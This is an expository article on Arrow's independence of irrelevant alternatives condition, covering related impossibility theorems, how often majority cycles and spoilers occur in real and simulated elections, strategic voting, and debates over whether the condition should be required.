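Without weak Pareto, a fixed ranking satisfies Arrow's remaining conditions, but only because it ignores everyone's preferences. Robert Wilson's 1972 theorem adds a mild requirement called non-imposition. *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition* (Tanaka, 2003) defines it to mean that for any x and y, some profile leads the group to rank x at least as high as y. This excludes any rule that always puts one option strictly above another.

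Wilson proved that unrestricted domain, independence and non-imposition leave only three possibilities: there is a dictator, there is a reversed dictator (someone whose every strict preference the group ranking reverses), or the group is indifferent between all options in every profile. Once non-imposition holds, weak Pareto therefore serves only to exclude the reversed dictator and universal indifference in Arrow's theorem. Tanaka's proof of a closely related theorem finds the reversed dictator by dividing coalitions in much the same way as above, except that these coalitions always get the opposite of what they want.

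Dropping non-imposition allows more rules. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) lists all those that satisfy independence and always produce a ranking when ties are not allowed. Each such rule sorts the options into tiers and always ranks a higher tier above a lower one. Within a tier of three or more options, the rule follows one voter's ranking or its reverse. The ranking within a tier can depend on more than one voter only if the tier has two options.

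The village could, for example, always rank the pool and the hall above the garden and the library, and decide the order within each pair by majority vote. No member would be a dictator and no cycle could occur. But the pool would stay above the library even if all thirteen members preferred the library.

Bengt Hansson had reached a starker result in 1969. He required equal treatment of voters, so that exchanging two people's ballots does not change the result, and equal treatment of options, so that renaming the options only renames the result. The only rule that meets these requirements along with unrestricted domain and independence is universal indifference, which ranks all options as tied however people vote.

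Hansson's result also follows from Wilson's theorem. Equal treatment of options guarantees non-imposition, because a rule that always ranked x above y would also always have to rank y above x, which is impossible. Equal treatment of voters then excludes both a dictator and a reversed dictator, leaving only a rule that returns the same tie whatever people want. Hansson did not assume weak Pareto, so giving it up doesn't help anyone who wants fairness between voters and between options.

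### How often cycles must occur

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a non-dictatorial rule satisfying the other conditions fails for at least one profile. If n voters each pick one of the six strict rankings of three options at random, this means the probability of failure is at least 1 in 6^n. For 100 voters, that lower bound is less than 1 in 10^77. A group could reasonably ignore a risk that small, so mathematicians have looked for better estimates.

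For pairwise majority, the calculation is short. Consider the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", and score each one +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. There is a cycle exactly when all three scores are equal. If c is the average product of two of the scores, and is the same for every two, the probability of a cycle is

(1 + 3c) / 4.

For one voter's preferences, c is −1/3, because the scores for A against B and B against C match in two of the six rankings (A, B, C and C, B, A) and differ in the other four. Under a dictatorship, the group's preferences are those of one voter, so the probability of a cycle is (1 − 1) / 4 = 0. If the three results were unrelated, c would be 0 and a cycle would occur a quarter of the time.

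Majority voting lies in between. With three voters, 12 of the 216 profiles (5.6 percent) produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, c approaches about −0.216 and the probability of a cycle approaches 8.8 percent. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, traces this figure to Guilbaud's 1952 work.

Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, extended the analysis from majority voting to other rules for three options that satisfy independence. He considered balanced rules, which are equally likely to rank any two options in either order. If such a rule almost never produces a cycle, it must be almost a dictatorship or a reversed dictatorship, which always returns the reverse of one voter's ranking. Specifically, if the probability of a cycle is below ε, the rule's result differs from that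 of some ordinary or reversed dictatorship in at most a fraction Kε of all profiles, where K is a constant that does not depend on the number of voters.

Kalai also found that if a rule gives all voters symmetrical roles, the probability of a cycle is at least 8.08 percent as the number of voters grows. Majority voting is close to this minimum, at 8.8 percent. Mossel and two colleagues later proved that, in large electorates, majority voting produces the fewest cycles of any balanced rule in which no voter has much influence.

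Unbalanced rules are harder to analyze because a rule that nearly always puts the same option first will rarely produce a cycle, even if it is far from a dictatorship. Mossel therefore measured a rule's distance from the whole list of cycle-free rules, including those with tiers. The proof relies on pivotal voters, who can change the result on a pair by changing their ballots. If one voter is pivotal for A against B while another is pivotal for B against C, at least one of their 36 combinations of rankings produces a cycle. Independence makes this possible because each pair is decided separately.

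If a rule satisfies independence but differs from every cycle-free rule in at least a share ε of profiles, Mossel's theorem guarantees a minimum probability of cycles that depends on ε but not on the number of voters. For three options, Mossel's bound was exp(−C/ε^21), where C is a constant. When ε is one tenth, this is exp(−C × 10^21), which is extremely small.

*A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Keller, 2012) improved the bound to a constant times ε³ and showed that no bound of a substantially different form could be better. Halving a rule's distance from the cycle-free rules therefore divides the guaranteed probability by eight. However, the constant in the proof is extremely small, and Keller thought it was very far from the best possible.

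In practice, the useful figures are those of 8 percent and more, which apply to rules that spread influence widely. For other rules, the theorems show that the risk of a cycle cannot approach zero as the electorate grows, but they do not show that the risk is large enough to notice. Real voters do not choose their rankings at random. Mossel's theorem still applies when voters favor some rankings over others, as long as each ranking is as likely as its reverse and every ranking is possible, but the guaranteed probability of a cycle falls as the least likely ranking becomes rarer.

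## How voting rules break the condition, and how often

For the voting rules that people actually use, violations of independence are easy to construct, and a few real elections contain them.

### Vote splitting

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example based on the 2016 Republican presidential primaries, many of which used plurality rule. Three groups of voters rank Donald Trump, John Kasich and Marco Rubio, and only the middle group's ranking differs between the two profiles.

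| Voters | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

In the first profile, Trump wins under plurality with 40 percent, ahead of Kasich with 35 and Rubio with 25. Kasich and Rubio split the vote of the people who do not want Trump. In the second profile, the middle group has moved Rubio to the bottom, and Kasich beats Trump by 60 percent to 40. Plurality violates Arrow's condition because the result between Kasich and Trump changes even though the same 60 percent prefer Kasich to Trump in both profiles.

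A runoff between the top two candidates would solve the problem here, because Kasich would face Trump and beat him by 60 percent to 40. But a runoff doesn't protect Kasich if Rubio has enough support to push him into third place. If the middle group makes up 35 percent of the voters and the last group 25, Trump and Rubio reach the runoff, and Trump wins it by 65 percent to 35. If Rubio's supporters then move him to the bottom of their rankings, Kasich has 60 percent of the first places and wins in the first round, although again nobody has changed how they rank Kasich and Trump. Instant-runoff voting gives the same results, since with three candidates both methods eliminate just one before the final count.

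The percentages are invented. Maskin uses a version of the example with Ted Cruz in place of Rubio in an earlier paper, *A Modified Version of Arrow's IIA Condition*. He calls it stylized, but notes that Trump won a series of primaries in which his opponents together received more votes than he did.

The Borda count elects Kasich with all of these group sizes and profiles. One candidate's lead over another in Borda points on a ballot depends only on how many candidates are ranked between them. Rubio is never ranked between Kasich and Trump, whereas y was ranked between x and z in Arrow's Borda example. Maskin uses this difference to defend a weaker condition that the Borda count satisfies.

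### When a candidate does not run

A spoiler is a losing candidate whose presence, or rise in some voters' rankings, changes which of two other candidates wins. In everyday speech the word refers to presence, so Rubio spoils the election for Kasich if Kasich would have won if Rubio had not run. Arrow's framework cannot express this directly because its list of candidates is fixed, so Maskin treats a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. The second profile above then represents an election without Rubio.

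The translation works only if the rule treats a candidate ranked last on every ballot like an absent one. Plurality does, because such a candidate receives no votes. The Borda count does too, because adding the candidate gives each of the others one more point per ballot. Some rules do not, such as anti-plurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places. If everyone ranks Rubio last, Kasich and Trump tie with no last places each, but Kasich would beat Trump if Rubio were not on the ballot.

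It also assumes that voters would rank Kasich and Trump in the same order whether or not Rubio ran. Blin's doubt about Arrow's dead candidate applies here too. In a real campaign, Rubio might also change some voters' minds about Trump by attacking him for months, or bring out supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home. Deleting a candidate's name from the ballots after an election may therefore give a different result from the one voters would have produced if the candidate had never entered.

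### Rules based on pairwise majority

Many rules elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and need a further procedure when there isn't. Copeland's rule, for example, gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie, and ranks candidates by their totals. When the majority preference is transitive, this ranking matches it.

A rule that follows the majority preference whenever it is transitive can violate Arrow's condition only if at least one of the two profiles being compared has a majority cycle or ties that are not transitive. If each voter ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, the majority verdict on x and y is also the same in both. When the majority preference is transitive in both, the rule follows that verdict each time, as the condition requires.

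Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, give a case with three voters. Two rank the candidates A, B, C and the third ranks them B, C, A, so Copeland's rule returns A, B, C. One of the first two voters then switches to C, A, B. The three rankings now form Condorcet's cycle, and Copeland's rule ties all the candidates at one point each. It no longer ranks A above B, even though no voter has changed how they rank those two.

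Resolving the cycle differently would not help, because no ranking can agree with all three majority results. Suppose a rule does not rank A above B, although the majority does. If every voter then moves C to the bottom, the cycle disappears and the rule has to rank A above B. The same argument applies to the other two results.

In a primer on Condorcet's method, Foley and Maskin (2025) apply several rules to a cycle in which 35 percent of voters rank the candidates x, y, z, 34 percent rank them y, z, x, and 31 percent rank them z, x, y. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, chooses x. Black's rule, which uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner, chooses y. Both choices depend on how voters rank the third candidate. If everyone ranked y last, z would beat x by 65 percent to 35, and if everyone ranked z last, x would beat y by 66 percent to 34.

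Even without a cycle, minimax can violate the condition in its ranking below first place. Suppose that nine voters prefer A to B by eight to one, A to C by six to three, and B to C by five to four. Minimax ranks A first and puts C above B, despite the majority for B over C, because C's worst defeat (six to three) is smaller than B's (eight to one). If everyone moved A to the bottom without changing how they rank B and C, B would have no defeats and would rank above C. But if every voter ranks B and C the same way in two profiles, minimax can elect B in one and C in the other only if at least one of the profiles has a cycle or a tie.

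### Alaska, August 2022

In August 2022, Alaska used instant-runoff voting to fill its seat in the US House of Representatives after the incumbent's death. The main candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, counted the ballots as follows, leaving out write-in candidates:

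| Ranking, best to worst | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Begich, Palin, Peltola | 27,053 |
| Begich, Peltola, Palin | 15,467 |
| Begich only | 11,290 |
| Palin, Begich, Peltola | 34,049 |
| Palin, Peltola, Begich | 3,652 |
| Palin only | 21,272 |
| Peltola, Begich, Palin | 47,407 |
| Peltola, Palin, Begich | 4,645 |
| Peltola only | 23,747 |

Peltola had 75,799 first-place votes, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. But Begich was the Condorcet winner, since voters preferred him to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Palin was a spoiler, because Begich would have won if every voter had ranked her last and kept the other two in the same order.

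Begich's lead of 8,408 over Peltola leaves some room for doubt, because 21,272 voters ranked only Palin. About 70 percent of them would have had to prefer Peltola to overturn that lead. This is unlikely, because nine in ten Palin supporters who gave a second choice chose Begich.

Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, recounted the election with five versions of the Borda count, which differ in their points scales and in how they treat incomplete ballots. Begich wins under all five, and would still win if Palin or Peltola withdrew, but his lead over Peltola depends on where voters placed Palin. One version divides a ballot's unused points equally among the candidates the voter left unranked, and gives Begich 400,369.5 points to Peltola's 375,646. By Fox and Bruyns's slightly different count, 27,165 voters ranked Begich first, Palin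 second and Peltola last. If those voters had swapped Palin and Peltola, Peltola would have won with 402,811 points, even though no voter would have changed how they ranked her against Begich.

The same version of the Borda count would have created a spoiler in that year's election for District 6 of the Alaska state House. Sarah Vance had 4,960 of the 9,519 first-place votes, a majority, so no spoiler was possible under instant-runoff voting. But on the ballots that Fox and Bruyns list, the Borda count puts Louis Flora ahead of Vance by 20,871 points to 20,778.5. Without the third candidate, Ginger Bryant, who had only 351 first-place votes, Vance would have beaten Flora by 5,001 votes to 4,393. Bryant made the difference because 2,118 of Flora's supporters ranked her above Vance, which gave Flora a two-point lead over Vance on each of those ballots. Most of Vance's supporters ranked nobody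 else, so she led Flora by only 1.5 points on each of theirs.

### Spoilers in real elections

A larger study of instant-runoff voting, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, covers 182 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first places. The authors deleted losing candidates from the ballots and recounted. They found spoilers in three elections, or 1.6 percent. (McCune and Wilson had earlier found two in 170 elections, 147 of which are also in the larger sample.)

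The three include Alaska's special election and the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. Bob Kiss won in Burlington, but he would have lost to Andy Montroll by 4,067 votes to 3,477 if the Republican Kurt Wright had not run. Burlington then repealed ranked-choice voting, although Fox and Bruyns's data include ranked-choice elections there again in 2023.

The third was a 2021 Minneapolis city council race, which produced a cycle. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports that, head to head, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Worlobah won the instant runoff, but would have lost to Gordon if Arab had not been running. In any cycle of three, whoever wins would lose to one of the others if the third withdrew, under any rule that decides between two candidates by majority.

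The 1.6 percent figure could be too high or too low, depending on how it is used. It excludes elections in which a candidate had a majority of first-place votes, where a spoiler is impossible. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that there were at least 100 of these, so the rate among all ranked-choice elections is lower. But they could not test every combination of losing candidates in the largest fields, such as the 35 who ran for mayor of Minneapolis in 2013. In 72 of the elections, voters could not rank every candidate, so the ballots omit some of their preferences.

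Todd and Volić examined a more recent set of 538 American elections, including those with a first-round majority and 28 held by the American Psychological Association. They looked for Condorcet winners rather than spoilers, and found one in all but two elections. The exceptions were the Minneapolis race and a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson won in Oakland, but would have lost to Pecolia Manigo by 46 votes if Nick Resnick had not run. In two others, Burlington and Alaska, instant-runoff voting failed to elect the Condorcet winner, so at least four of the elections, or 0.7 percent, had spoilers.

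A Condorcet rule would rarely face the problem in their data. A candidate who beats every other one-on-one, called a Condorcet winner, still does so when losers are removed. A rule that always elects this candidate can therefore have a spoiler only when there is no Condorcet winner. Of the 1,936 American, Scottish and Australian elections they studied, 16 had none, or 0.8 percent. (All their Australian elections had a Condorcet winner, but Foley and Maskin cite an Australian election without one, a mayoral race in New South Wales.) By contrast, about 26 percent of 22,309 polls from an online voting service had no Condorcet winner. Those polls often have many options and few voters, which makes both ties and cycles more likely.

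Rates are higher in elections for several seats. In *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, Brubach and Jones (2024) used ballots from 999 Scottish local elections to check whether removing a losing candidate changed the set of winners. It did so in 49 elections under the Scottish form of the single transferable vote, which extends instant-runoff voting to several seats, and in 24 under the Meek version, which transfers votes by a more elaborate calculation.

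None of these studies measures spoilers in elections held under plurality, because those ballots record only a first choice. The ballots from 2000, for example, cannot show whether Al Gore would have won the US presidency if Ralph Nader had not run, as many people believe. The studies also cover only the candidates who stayed in the race. A fourth candidate in Alaska, Al Gross, withdrew before the vote, and Foley and Maskin point out that the voting system can affect who decides to run.

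### Violations in simulated elections

Simulations of Arrow's condition produce far higher figures. Dougherty and Heckelman's *The probability of violating Arrow's conditions* (2020) studied elections with three options, and Pandit and Cutrone extended this to six options and up to 10,000 voters. For each rule and setting, Pandit and Cutrone generated 10,000 random profiles. For each pair of options in a profile, they generated 500 more profiles in which the number of voters preferring each option to the other stayed the same. They counted a violation if the group ranking of the pair changed in any of these.

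The table shows the results for 10,000 voters, assuming every possible tally of how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely. Ranked pairs accepts majority results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle.

| Rule | Violations, three options | Violations, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, instant-runoff voting and minimax | 100% | 100% |
| Copeland | 99.98% | 100% |
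| Borda count | 84.12% | 99.90% |
| Ranked pairs | 75.87% | 98.66% |
| Pairwise majority | 0% | 0% |

With five or more options, every rule except pairwise majority almost always violates the condition. Pairwise majority never violates it, but fails to produce a transitive ranking for 6.3 percent of profiles with three options and 24.1 percent with four.

Some of Dougherty and Heckelman's rates were lower than the newer figures, by about 20 percentage points for Copeland's rule. They had concluded that the rule cannot violate the condition when a majority of voters share the same ranking, but Pandit and Cutrone disproved this with a three-voter example. The newer figures may still be slightly too low, because 500 random profiles can miss a violation.

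These percentages count profiles for which some other profile, with the same preferences on one pair, gives a different ranking of that pair. They are not the chance that an election has a spoiler, because the other profile may look nothing like what the voters would submit, and the pair whose order changes need not include the winner. Under plurality such a profile always exists. If x leads y, moving a third option to the top of every ballot leaves x and y tied with no first places. For ranked pairs, the 76 percent rate is about twelve times the share of profiles in which the majority preference is not transitive. In most violations, the original profile has no majority cycle, and the ranking changes only because the other profile has one.

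## Reasons for and against requiring the condition

Almost every voting rule in use violates Arrow's condition, but this counts against those rules only if there is good reason to require the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that surprisingly little has been written to justify it since Arrow published his theorem. Maskin values it mainly because it prevents vote splitting. Arrow gave other reasons, and later writers added more.

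### Preferences nobody can observe

Arrow's story about the candidate who dies after polling left many readers unconvinced, and in 1963 he offered a different argument. He held that welfare judgments should rest on observable behaviour. If a society can choose only among certain options, we could ideally observe everyone's preferences among those, but there is "no way to observe preferences among alternatives not feasible for society". In *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) recall the simple test he had in mind, which was to offer someone a choice between x and y and see which she takes. Nobody can run this test with an unavailable option.

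Hansson replied in 1973 that the argument covers too few cases. Condition 3 applies to every set of options, including sets that leave out an available option. If x, y and z are all available, people's preferences about z are as observable as any others, yet under the condition the group's ranking of x and y cannot depend on them.

Mackie makes a similar point about the American presidential election of 2000. Whether voters preferred George Washington to Abraham Lincoln should clearly have no bearing on how the electorate ranked Al Gore and George W. Bush. But Arrow's condition also excludes what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Mackie concludes that the case for the condition equivocates between two senses of "irrelevant". The condition is appealing because it excludes preferences about options nobody can choose, but it also excludes preferences about options that are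 irrelevant only in the sense of not being x or y.

A defender can repair the argument by adding Arrow's requirement that the group have a single ranking for all menus. Suppose only x and y are available one day. Nobody can then test preferences about z, so the group must choose using only preferences between x and y. If it must use the same ranking when z is available, its ranking of x and y cannot depend on preferences about z then either. The repair works only for a group that needs one ranking for every menu, and an electorate that votes afresh on each list of candidates does not need one. It also counts only choices among available options as evidence of preferences, although people can rank unavailable options in a survey. In Arrow's own story, the voters had already ranked the candidate who died.

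### When tastes change

The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 to any comparison between profiles. He agreed that the group may need a new ranking if people's tastes change, but he saw no reason why it should resemble the old one. In his words, we would have "a new world and a new order". Arrow's condition does require a resemblance, because the group's ranking of x and y must stay the same if people change their minds only about z.

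Other economists took Little's objection to support the approach of Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who wanted a ranking of social states for the preferences that people actually have. Samuelson wrote in 1967 that this required only one of the possible profiles, though "it could be any one". Amartya Sen took him to mean that a rule should handle every profile but may treat each as a separate problem. On this reading Arrow's theorem does not apply, because the group rankings for different profiles need not be related.

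In 1976 Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved impossibility theorems that need only one profile. They replaced independence with strong neutrality, which requires society to rank two pairs of alternatives the same way if individuals' preferences over them follow the same pattern within that profile. Strong neutrality still prevents society from treating the two transfers between Peter and Paul differently, so someone who wants to take inequality into account can reject it as easily as independence.

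Little's objection suits an observer who knows what people want and is judging which state of society is best. It is less convincing for elections, because officials must choose a procedure before they see the ballots. Serge Kolm suggested in 1996 that when we justify using a procedure, its results for preferences people do not actually have matter. Voters might reasonably ask for some consistency among those results, but they can have that without independence. The Borda count violates independence, yet an option that rises on some ballots while nothing else changes never falls in its group ranking. Arrow's condition is therefore only one of several connections between profiles that a group could demand.

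### What strategic voting has to do with it

Arrow deliberately left strategic voting out of his theory, but some of his defenders now consider resistance to it the best reason for requiring independence. Patty and Penn (2014), in *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, link the two by restating the condition in terms of a single voter. If one person's ranking of z changes and nothing else does, the group's ranking of x and y must not change.

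For a rule that handles every profile, the pairwise form is equivalent to requiring that no single voter can change the group's ranking of x and y without changing their own ranking of the two. If each voter ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, we can turn the first profile into the second by changing one voter's ballot at a time. If the group ranks x and y differently at the end, its ranking must have changed at a step where one voter changed their ballot but not their ranking of x and y.

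In an example from Patty and Penn, two voters with the rankings x, y, z and y, z, x use the Borda count. Option y gets three points, x two and z one. If the first voter submits x, z, y instead, all three options tie at two points. She still ranks x above y, but y no longer beats x. If the tie-break favours x, she can elect her favourite by pretending to prefer z to y.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that nearly every rule has this problem. A rule that selects one winner from each profile is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem states that if such a rule accepts every profile and at least three options can win, it is strategy-proof only if the same person's favourite always wins.

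The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows from Arrow's because any strategy-proof voting rule defines a group ranking that satisfies independence. This assumes that voters' rankings are strict and that there are at least three options, each of which wins for some profile. The group ranks x above y in a given profile if x wins after every voter moves both to the top of their ballot, keeping their order between the two.

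The argument relies mainly on one fact about strategy-proof rules: if x wins and a voter then changes her ballot without moving anything from below x to above it, x must still win. Suppose y won instead. If she ranked y above x on her old ballot, someone with those preferences would gain by submitting the new ballot. Otherwise, she ranked x above y on both ballots, and someone with the new preferences would gain by submitting the old one.

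| Property of the comparisons | Reason |
|---|---|
| An option that everyone ranks first wins | It wins for some profile. Raising it to the top of every ballot and reordering the rest puts nothing above it |
| Either x or y wins when both are at the top | If z won, it would still win after everyone put x first, but x has to win then |
| Independence | Two profiles that agree on x and y now differ only in the order of the options below them. Reordering those puts nothing above the winner |
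| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, x is now first on every ballot |
| No cycles | Move x, y and z to the top together. If x wins, it still wins after everyone drops y or z to third place, so it beats both |

The comparisons therefore form a ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and independence, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator. The option that won on the original ballots tops this ranking, because raising it and any one rival to the top of every ballot puts no new option above it. The dictator's favourite therefore always wins.

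The same construction shows why plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Borda count are open to manipulation. When x and y fill the first two places on every ballot, all three rules choose between them by majority. For Condorcet's three voters, these majority comparisons form a cycle, so none of the rules can be strategy-proof. Under plurality, for example, each option gets one vote. If ties are broken alphabetically, A wins, but voter 2, who ranks the options B, C, A, can elect C by voting for it.

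In *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem*, Man and Takayama derive both Arrow's theorem and the Muller-Satterthwaite theorem from a more general result. The Muller-Satterthwaite theorem states that only dictatorial rules have the property used above, that a winner keeps winning when nothing moves above it.

Blin thought the strongest reason to require independence was its link to strategy-proofness, since "one can hardly argue against the desirability of strategy-proofness". He cited Satterthwaite's finding that strategy-proof rules correspond one to one with social welfare functions that satisfy weak Pareto and independence. McLean argued in 2003 that without independence "you have gross manipulability".

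But when every profile is possible, the correspondence only matches dictatorships with dictatorships. A group without a dictator cannot get honest voting by adopting independence, because no rule available to it both satisfies independence and produces a ranking for every profile. Miller (2018) concludes in *Reflections on Arrow’s theorem and voting rules* that real voting rules can be neither strategy-proof nor spoiler-proof. He adds that pairwise majority is both, except that it sometimes produces cycles, which seem to be rare. The argument from strategic voting is therefore more useful where cycles cannot occur.

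### Majority rule without cycles

Dasgupta and Maskin, who study that case, give two reasons for wanting a strategy-proof rule. If voters misreport their preferences, the rule does not produce the result its designers intended. Strategic voting also burdens citizens, who must work out how everyone else will vote as well as what they themselves think of the candidates.

Their other requirements are weak Pareto, equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of candidates, and a clear winner in all but exceptional cases. They also require contraction consistency, the condition that a winner still wins after losing candidates drop out. They call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, but say they could have used Arrow's condition instead.

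Majority rule, which elects the Condorcet winner, meets all these requirements if the possible rankings cannot combine into a cycle. It is strategy-proof because any group of voters who prefer y to the Condorcet winner x already rank y above x, so misreporting cannot give y any more votes against x.

Dasgupta and Maskin also prove that no other rule meets the requirements, however preferences are restricted. Suppose a rule elects y when 60 percent of voters prefer x to y. If it treats voters and candidates equally, it must elect x when 60 percent prefer y. A third of y's supporters could then pretend to prefer x. With 60 percent of ballots now favoring x, the rule would elect y, as they wanted. A strategy-proof rule must therefore follow the majority when there are two candidates. Contraction consistency extends this to larger fields, because if y won although most voters preferred x, y would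 have to win again after the other candidates withdrew.

Twenty percent of an electorate would be hard to coordinate, so Dasgupta and Maskin show that the result still holds if only arbitrarily small groups can misreport together. Voters might also create a false cycle by submitting rankings that nobody sincerely holds. To prevent this, they have the rule choose at random from the smallest set of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. If x is the true Condorcet winner but some z beats x in the submitted rankings, at least one conspirator must have falsely ranked z above x. He risks electing z, whom he likes less than x, and Dasgupta and Maskin assume that this risk deters him.

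Cycles cannot arise if preferences are single-peaked or if every group of three candidates includes one whom nobody ranks second. Dasgupta and Maskin think Donald Trump was such a candidate in 2016. In either kind of electorate, independence is compatible with everything else Dasgupta and Maskin ask of a rule, so there is little reason to give it up.

Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, disputes that strategic voting is a problem, calling it "a boon, not a bane". He cites research by Bianco and colleagues in which strategic voting kept results near the centre of opinion when majority voting might otherwise have produced almost any result. He also thinks other writers have greatly exaggerated the scope for manipulation.

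### What rankings of other options can reveal

Another objection is that independence makes a group discard useful information. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion* (Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński, 2024) illustrates this with an example of 102 options. In it, 51 percent of voters rank x first, y second and the other hundred options below. The remaining 49 percent rank y first and x last, with the other hundred in between. A majority prefers x to y, but the ballots suggest that the minority cares far more about the choice. The Borda count chooses y, while plurality and Copeland's rule choose x.

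To measure the value of such information, they assume that each option gives each voter some utility and that these utilities can meaningfully be added. The pairwise distortion of a rule is the total utility of the better of two options divided by the total utility of the one the rule ranks higher. A value of 1 means that the rule chose correctly, and 1.1 means that the better option offered 10 percent more total utility than the one the rule ranked higher.

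The utilities came from three sources. In the first, each voter's utility for each option was a random number between 0 and 1. In the second, voters and options had random positions on a plane, and the distance from each voter to the chosen option replaced utility. The third was a set of real ratings of 16 bars by 95 people, on a scale from one to five. Each source yielded 10,000 random profiles of 30 voters and up to 15 options.

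Pairwise majority ignores additional options, so its average distortion did not change as they were added. The Borda count and Copeland's rule did better than majority, and their advantage grew with the number of options. Plurality did worse than majority and deteriorated with more options, because each ballot gives information about only one of them. These averages differed by a few percent at most, but the differences were larger for the worst pair in each profile. However, the Borda count did worse than majority on average when voters and options had random positions on a line instead of a plane.

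The paper then calculates worst cases on a line, placing the voters where the rule performs worst and the additional options either where they help most or where they harm most. The table gives the results for 15 options. Odd Borda is a variant that awards 0 points for last place, then 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

| Rule | Distortion, most helpful positions | Distortion, most harmful positions |
|---|---|---|
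| Pairwise majority | 3 | 3 |
| Plurality | 3 | No limit |
| Borda count | 1.14 | 29 |
| Odd Borda | 1.07 | 55 |

The figure of 3 for majority rule comes from a case where the vote splits evenly. Half the voters stand at y, the other half stand midway between x and y, and the tie goes to x. If x and y are one kilometre apart, the average distance is 750 metres to x and 250 metres to y. Adding an option between x and y would help to reveal that x's supporters hardly care which of the two wins.

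The figure of 29 comes from an example with 15 voters. Fourteen of them are very close to x but slightly closer to all 13 additional options, so they rank x second to last and y last. The fifteenth is about halfway between x and y, and ranks y first and x last. Each of the fourteen gives x one point more than y, while the fifteenth gives y fourteen points more than x. The two options therefore tie, and the tie-break can select y.

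Delemazure and colleagues consider the helpful positions more natural because they are evenly spaced between x and y, whereas the harmful ones bunch nearly all the options together. They recommend keeping independence if an opponent can choose the additional options. Their calculations also assume that voters rank the options sincerely. The Borda count can improve on majority because it uses where voters place other options, but strategic voters can misreport those placements.

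### Comparisons without a common scale

The distortion study adds up different people's utilities, which Arrow thought made no sense, so it measures the loss from requiring independence only for someone who already accepts such sums. Arrow wrote that his requirements together "serve to exclude interpersonal comparison of social utility", whether by direct measurement or by comparison with other options. *Is democracy meaningless?* (2003), Mackie's chapter on the condition in *Democracy Defended*, traces these two exclusions to different requirements. Allowing only rankings as inputs already excludes direct measurement. Independence also excludes the indirect method, which uses the gap between x and y on a ballot to measure how much the voter cares.

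Patty and Penn defend the ban as a way of recognising that some values have no common measure. They are answering Richard Pildes and Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in 1990 that Arrow's theorem is irrelevant to democracy because people pursue many values that do not lie on a single scale. Patty and Penn agree that people have such values but think the theorem describes exactly that situation. In *Social Choice Defended* (2014), the next chapter of their book, they argue that Arrow's conditions are desirable and apply to many real decisions, and that many critics have misread the theorems.

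The defence of the condition is most persuasive when the list of options is arbitrary. In the example with 102 options, the hundred others determine how heavily one voter's preference for y counts against another's for x. If those hundred are near copies of one another, as in the worst case for the Borda count, a large gap on a ballot may reflect a trivial difference. If they are varied and nobody chose them to influence the result, the gap is better evidence of a strong preference. Someone can accept that evidence without believing that voters' preferences can be measured on an exact common scale, so the lack of such a scale does not by itself justify ignoring every other option.

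Mackie says the condition is "not adequately justified in the abstract", though he notes that Keith Dowding took the opposite view in 2006. He also cites experiments by Davies and colleagues in which almost all the participants rejected it. Arrow called his conditions value judgments, so it matters whether people accept them. But the participants' rejection of this one doesn't establish which condition a group should give up when it also wants a complete ranking and protection against strategic voters.

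## Letting strength of preference count

How far apart a voter ranks two options is some evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other, but Arrow's condition forbids the group to use it. Anyone who wants strong preferences to count for more must either weaken the condition or ask people for more than a ranking.

### A third option as a measuring stick

Maskin weakens the condition. In his main example, only the smaller group's ranking differs between the two profiles.

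| Voters | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | x, z, y | x, y, z |
| 55% | y, x, z | y, x, z |

The Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. In the first profile, x gets 245 points per hundred voters, y gets 210 and z gets 145. In the second, y gains a point from each of the 45 voters who moved it up and beats x by 255 to 245, although nobody has changed how they rank x and y.

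Maskin finds the new result reasonable. He values Arrow's condition because it prevents vote splitting, which doesn't occur here because z never comes first on any ballot. But the move does provide evidence about the 45 percent, who probably see a bigger difference between x and y when they rank z between them than when they rank z below both.

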